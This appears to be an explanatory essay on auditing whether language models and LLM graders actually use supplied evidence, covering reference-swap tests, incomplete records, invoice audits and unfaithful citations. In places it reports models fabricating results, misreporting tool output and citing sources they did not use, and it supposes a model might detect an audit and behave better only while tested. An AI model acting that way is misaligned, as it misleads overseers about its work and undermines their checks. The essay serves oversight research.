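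0.9 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s).

An agent that always defers has an accuracy of s, which is higher only if s is above 80%. Even a very good tool can fall short of this. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a tool that was right 98% of the time had only a 72% chance of being right when it contradicted a prior of 95%. With those figures, always deferring would lower accuracy on the conflicts from 76% to 72%.

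Telling models to rely on a tool can also make them fabricate more often when the tool's result is missing. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, this instruction raised the fabrication rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 8.43% to 13.95%, and that of three other models by 6 to 17 points. A firmer version led to a rate of 12.06% for Gemini, so the effect did not simply grow with the strength of the instruction.

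Training therefore needs to include correct, wrong and missing results, and to reward the right response to each. Even teaching models to resist wrong results has proved difficult. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on examples that included successful resistance to corrupted searches, two of the models adopted false results more often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers with both good and corrupted results lowered the adoption rate in one model from 83.1% to 80.6% and raised it slightly in the other two. The best of the main training methods taught the models to prefer responses that resisted the false result, and it lowered the rate by 1 to 5 percentage points.

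## What this means for people who rely on a model's reading

An *overseer* is a person or system that relies on a model's report instead of reading all the evidence. Suppose a company asks a model to read 1,000 invoices and report when each payment is due. Payment is due after 30 days on 950 of them, which is the answer the model's priors favor, and at some other time on the remaining 50. A model that answers "30 days" every time without opening the invoices is 95% accurate but misses all 50 exceptions. A model that reports every ordinary invoice and 60% of the exceptions correctly is 98% accurate. Its accuracy is three points higher, and the overseer learns about 30 exceptions that the first model missed.

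A few misread ordinary invoices make accuracy even less informative:

| Model | Exceptions reported correctly | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "30 days" | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Reads the invoices | 30 of 50 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Reads the invoices, but misreads 2% of the ordinary ones | 30 of 50 | 19 | 96.1% |

A small spot check doesn't reliably tell the two models apart either. An overseer who opens 50 invoices at random will find, on average, 2.5 errors by the model that reads nothing and one by the model in the second row. But there is a 27% chance of finding no more than one error by the model that reads nothing.

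The same thing happened in VQA. Kervadec and colleagues found that training on raw data barely lowered UpDn's overall accuracy but reduced its accuracy on the rarest answers by about a quarter.

### Graders that overrule the reference

Developers often oversee a language model by having another model grade its answers against a reference answer. The grader can fail to use the reference, just as a model can fail to use any other evidence it is given.

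Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 graders with questions from four datasets. They replaced each reference with a wrong answer and wrote a one-sentence candidate answer to match each version. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", this gives four pairings:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict the grader should give |
|---|---|---|
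| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The task requires only comparing two names, not knowing the book. The accuracy gap is the difference between the average accuracy on the two pairings with the original reference and the average on the two with the swapped reference. The next table shows results on science questions, where the swapped reference was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The last two columns split the swapped-reference accuracy by pairing.

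| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected almost every answer, including 86% of those that matched the reference, not because it guessed at random. It seems to have accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own memory, while Qwen3-4B mostly accepted an answer that agreed with either. A grader that relied only on memory would have scored 0%.

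When a surprising reference answer is right, a grader like GPT-4o penalizes a model for reading the exception correctly, and if developers train on its grades, they teach the model to stop doing so. A grader like Qwen3-4B instead passes a model that ignored the exception.

GPT-5's small loss shows that a grader can do this task well. Larger models did not always do better, and some had a bigger gap than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning seemed to help the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, whose gap on the science questions was 49.3 points without reasoning and 13.8 points in the version trained to reason.

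To check that conflict with memory was the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a grader had answered differently from the original reference, and made the grader's answer the new reference. On questions from Google searches, the gap almost disappeared, so the graders could follow the procedure when the new reference matched their own answer. But if graders relied on memory, they should have done worse with the original reference, which contradicted their answer, and the gap should have become negative. Perhaps graders are less confident in their answers to questions they get wrong.

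Two other results fit the explanation better. The gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly. It was larger when the new reference was a famous person such as Elizabeth II than when it was someone obscure, probably because a grader has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as an answer.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy gap on the science questions, in points. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, which were wrong answers meant to sound reasonable, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland.

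| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to go only by the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| With examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Asking the grader for reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, the grader's reasoning explicitly rejected the reference, for example on the grounds that Mowgli's enemy should be Shere Khan.

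Doubting that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy is reasonable, but the grader's job was to compare an answer with a reference. If the reference seems wrong, the grader should still give the verdict that follows from it and report the possible mistake separately. The test accepted only a verdict, so it could not give credit for reporting the problem.

Random swaps did more harm than plausible ones for nearly every grader and dataset. A similar pattern appears when models read documents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates in retrieved passages and counted how often Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the original, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Part of this increase may be justified, since a careful reader would also be more likely to doubt a less plausible date.

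A test that only replaces values in a record at random may exaggerate how often a model ignores real exceptions, but one that makes only small changes won't show how the model handles a record that is correct but very unusual. Past exceptions are the best guide to which values to use. If late invoices typically allow 45 or 60 days, the test should mostly use those figures, plus a few extreme ones, and report the results for each size of change.

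The usual way of validating a grader, checking how often it agrees with another, would not reveal the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on 4,160 responses and found that they agreed on 98.2%, although the Gemini grader occasionally drew on outside knowledge. Two graders can agree this often without following the reference if it rarely contradicts the knowledge they share. In a small comparison with human graders, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge even when it had the reference answer. The paper suggests that stronger models may be worse, but GPT-5's results above suggest the opposite.

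### Graders that trust an incomplete record

Telling a grader to follow its reference more strictly would cause trouble if the reference had gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs often replace older ones, and the graders had to spot answers that cited an RFC that had already been replaced.

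The graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the record's 48 entries, and where an entry was missing, the record listed the old RFC as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each grader caught.

| Grader | Documents only | Record says "in force" | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
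|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

These graders relied on the record and neglected the documents, though both were supplied as evidence. Even when the line was limited to the true statement that no replacement was on record, the graders still made only 0 to 11 catches.

With the warning, three graders regained most of their catches, but their false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of 48 valid RFCs replaced when it had only the documents, none when it had the record, and 8 again when it had the warning. It seems to have switched from one source to the other instead of weighing them against each other.

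Shah and colleagues could detect these habits because they matched every wrong answer with three correct ones:

- one that cited the new RFC;
- one that cited the old RFC for a date before its replacement;
- one that cited a different old RFC, which a newer document had updated but not replaced.

A grader that objects to every old document would catch all the errors but fail on the earlier date. An open model in the researchers' pilot did almost that. The researchers also counted an error as caught only if the grader objected because the document had been replaced. This matters because graders often object for other reasons. When given only the documents, Claude Opus 4.5 found fault with 19 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the new RFC, but it did not dispute that the RFC was current in any of them.

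### An audit based on the VQA controls

An overseer can use the same kinds of controls to audit a model before relying on it. For the invoices, the audit would have five parts:

1. **Withhold the evidence.** Ask when payment is due without supplying the invoice. Count how often the model gives a date anyway and how often it is right. If the model must declare whether it received an invoice, a program can check this automatically.
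2. **Swap the evidence.** Change "30 days" to "45 days" everywhere on the invoice, and count how often the answer changes to 45. Run some unedited invoices twice as well, to see how often the answer changes for no reason.
3. **Vary the kind of shift.** Make small and large changes, to amounts and suppliers as well as dates. Turn some exceptions back into ordinary invoices, so that a model can't do well just by avoiding the usual answer.
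4. **Test the same model on ordinary cases.** Keep the prompt and settings the same too. In VQA, researchers missed large losses because they tested a retrained copy.
5. **Score exceptions separately.** Report the share of exceptions caught next to the number of false alarms.

If a supplier says that extra guidance made the model read better, the overseer can also ask for results with meaningless guidance, a control test that HINT and SCR failed.

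Suppose the auditor changes the due date on 200 invoices, and the model's answer changes to the new date on 120 of them. The rate is 120/200 = 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068,

or about 7 points either way. With only the 50 natural exceptions, the margin would be 14 points. To reduce it to 3 points, the auditor would need about 1,000 swaps.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 invoices come from ten suppliers and the model misreads one supplier's layout, it may get 20 of them wrong, so the real margin is wider. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) faced the same problem in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, where several claims could come from one answer. They computed their margins by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their claims, instead of single claims. An auditor could likewise draw whole suppliers,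 with all their invoices.

The 80 answers that did not change to the new date need a closer look, because some may repeat "30 days", while others may give a third figure or report a problem with the invoice. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark with true, false and insufficient passages, similarly sorts responses into "stick", "follow", "reject" and "wrong". Its main grader had also written the false passages, so the researchers had a different model regrade a sample of 200 responses. A simple program can compare due dates, but if an audit needs a language model as grader, that model should first pass a swapped-reference test of its own.

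### What an overseer can't conclude from each test

A model that can answer correctly without the evidence may still use the evidence when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) showed this for natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model given only the hypothesis classified 70% of the examples correctly, and one given both the premise and the hypothesis classified 91%. They then took 300 examples whose labels were easy to guess from the hypothesis alone and edited the premises so that a different label became correct. The full model predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of edit, and in 42% for the sixth.

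Removing evidence also creates an unnatural input. If the answer stays the same, the model may not need the evidence, or it may behave oddly when part of the input is missing. For this reason, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, preferred to replace the evidence with evidence from another example. On VQA v2, the model BLIP changed its answer 65.1% of the time when given a different photograph and 89.6% when given a different question.

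A swap can give misleading results. The original answer sometimes remains right by chance, as it did in 8% of the VQA pairs that the researchers checked by hand. A model can also change its answer without reading carefully. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only compares the words in two texts would pass the test, because unrelated texts share few words. The invoice audit should therefore count only changes to the new date.

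When GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy on ordinary inference questions rose, which hid a drop that their test revealed. The share of answers the model changed after a swap fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of them.

A test that changes a fact in only part of a passage can make models seem to neglect evidence more often than they do. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year 2029 in its text, and a model that answered "2016" might have taken the year from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of neglect.

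Testing a wider range of shifts covers more risks, but only those the auditor thought of. High accuracy on ordinary cases shows only that the model does no harm there, because a model that reads nothing would score just as well. A low score on real exceptions could be caused by layout rather than reliance on priors, since unusual invoices may also have unusual layouts. Testing the model on ordinary invoices whose dates the auditor has changed helps to separate the two causes. If the model does well on those but badly on the real exceptions, the layout is more likely to be the problem.

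The auditor must also decide what an exception is, since 60 days may be normal for one supplier and exceptional for another.

### Citations as proof of reading

A citation can't replace an audit, because a model can cite a page it didn't use to produce its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to produce it. For example, a model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attach a passage that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful. The researchers call this *post-rationalization*, and a reader can't distinguish it from faithful citation.

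Researchers had Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few cited words, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, 12% cited the altered document when it was a random one, and 57% did when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. The researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents without the added words.

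Khan and Bhuyan ran that control with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still available. This happened to 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. Without the added words, the rate was zero, because the researchers had chosen passages the model did not cite for that claim.

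The control made the greatest difference when the words were added to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in all of these cases before the change and in 79% to 90% of them afterward, so the added words had not attracted any citations, although the second figure looks alarming on its own.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers. None of them cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The sample was large enough to detect a change of about seven points. One would expect no improvement from a reward that doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites.

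The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a source. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the edited cartoon summary did contain some support for the claim, even though it made no sense there. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found evidence inside a model that supports the same reading. They replaced activations in Llama-3.1-8B to find the parts that determine whether it adds a citation, and concluded that those parts rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

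Abbas and colleagues tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the old value, that value must have come from memory. In six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims from memory, about as often as to claims that followed the passages. Each citation for a claim from memory pointed to a passage with a different value, because the researchers had removed the old value from every passage.

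The researchers checked citations automatically, using a natural language inference model to score how well the passages supported each claim. A working check would give claims from memory lower scores, but these scores separated them from the other claims no better than chance.

They argue that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This is a good argument about ordinary documents, where the passage usually does agree and a support check therefore can't detect that the citation is unfaithful. It doesn't explain this experiment, in which the cited passage contradicted the claim and a better checker should have seen that the dates differed. The checkers' failure to catch such contradictions is a separate problem.

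Flagging claims from memory directly would help. The most informative signal for this was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this signal identified the one from memory about 79% of the time. But claims from memory are rare, so at least 55% of the flags would still be false alarms. The signal also reflects whether a model can produce a value without the passages more than whether it answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of them.

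Even when a citation is unfaithful, a reader can confirm the claim by opening the cited document, as long as the document supports it. But if a model reports "30 days" and cites an invoice that says 45, a reader who opens the invoice will catch the mistake, while one who only sees that there is a citation will be misled. An overseer should therefore treat a citation as a place to check the claim. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence, separates three questions: whether the answer is right, whether the citation points to a supporting document, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

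### Stated reasons

A model's explanation is better evidence that it ignored the material it was given than that it used it. When a model grading an answer writes that the reference answer is wrong and then overrules it, there is little reason to doubt that account. An explanation that refers to an invoice is weaker evidence that the model relied on the invoice, since the model can write the explanation after settling on an answer. An explanation can also misreport the evidence, as when Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that a tool had returned 491 when it had returned 492.

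A model that reports no conflict can also mislead its reader. In the RFC study, the graders passed most of the missed errors without comment. Shah and colleagues then added disagreement between the record and the documents to the list of reasons graders could choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 14 of the 24 affected errors, so it could apparently detect many conflicts that it had no way to report in the original format. The other three graders chose it at most three times each. An overseer should give the model a place to report conflicts, but a blank there doesn't prove there were none.

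### Where the analogy with VQA breaks down

The reasons to expect models to neglect supplied evidence apply well beyond VQA. The controls also work elsewhere, because they require only that someone can change the evidence and observe the answer. The rates of neglect measured in VQA do not carry over to other tasks, and VQA was simpler than most real work in several ways.

A VQA answer is usually one word, so it is easy to tell whether it changed. A report on a contract may contain dozens of claims, each with its own evidence, and many have no single value to swap. Abbas and colleagues found an editable value in about 70% of answers to short factual questions, but in only 16.5% of longer explanations. Claims that depend on judgment, such as whether a clause is unusually strict, are the hardest to test by swapping a value.

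Priors are also harder to know. Asking a current model the question without the evidence shows its most likely answer but not how strong that prior is. Rules of thumb about which priors are strong may not apply to every model. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 kept their own answers much more often when the subject was famous, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference was only 1.5 points. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and the overseer should repeat the audit when the supplier updates the model.

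An invoice is also more likely to be wrong than a photograph. If the audit rewards only answers that follow the document, the overseer may choose a model that accepts every document as correct. The audit should therefore include some documents with detectable mistakes, such as an invoice whose due date falls before its date of issue. The right response is to report the due date as written and point out the problem. The overseer also has to decide how heavily to weight each kind of error, because a missed exception and a needless query are rarely equally serious.

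Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. This was not a concern with UpDn, but Abbas and colleagues saw signs of it in Qwen2.5-14B, which has only 14 billion parameters. In about a quarter of its answers, the model gave the edited value, stated the original one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did this once, and the smaller ones never did. An overseer wants to see such objections, but they also show that the model can detect an edit. A more capable model might detect one without mentioning it, and could then read more carefully during the audit than in ordinary use.

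Small, realistic edits reduce this risk, especially if the auditor removes every trace of the old value and mixes the edited invoices with the daily work. The auditor can also record real exceptions that people discover later and check how many the model had reported. If the model reported the new value in 60% of the edited invoices but caught only 30% of similar real exceptions, the audit overestimated its reliability on real exceptions, whether because the model recognized the test or because the real cases were harder to read.
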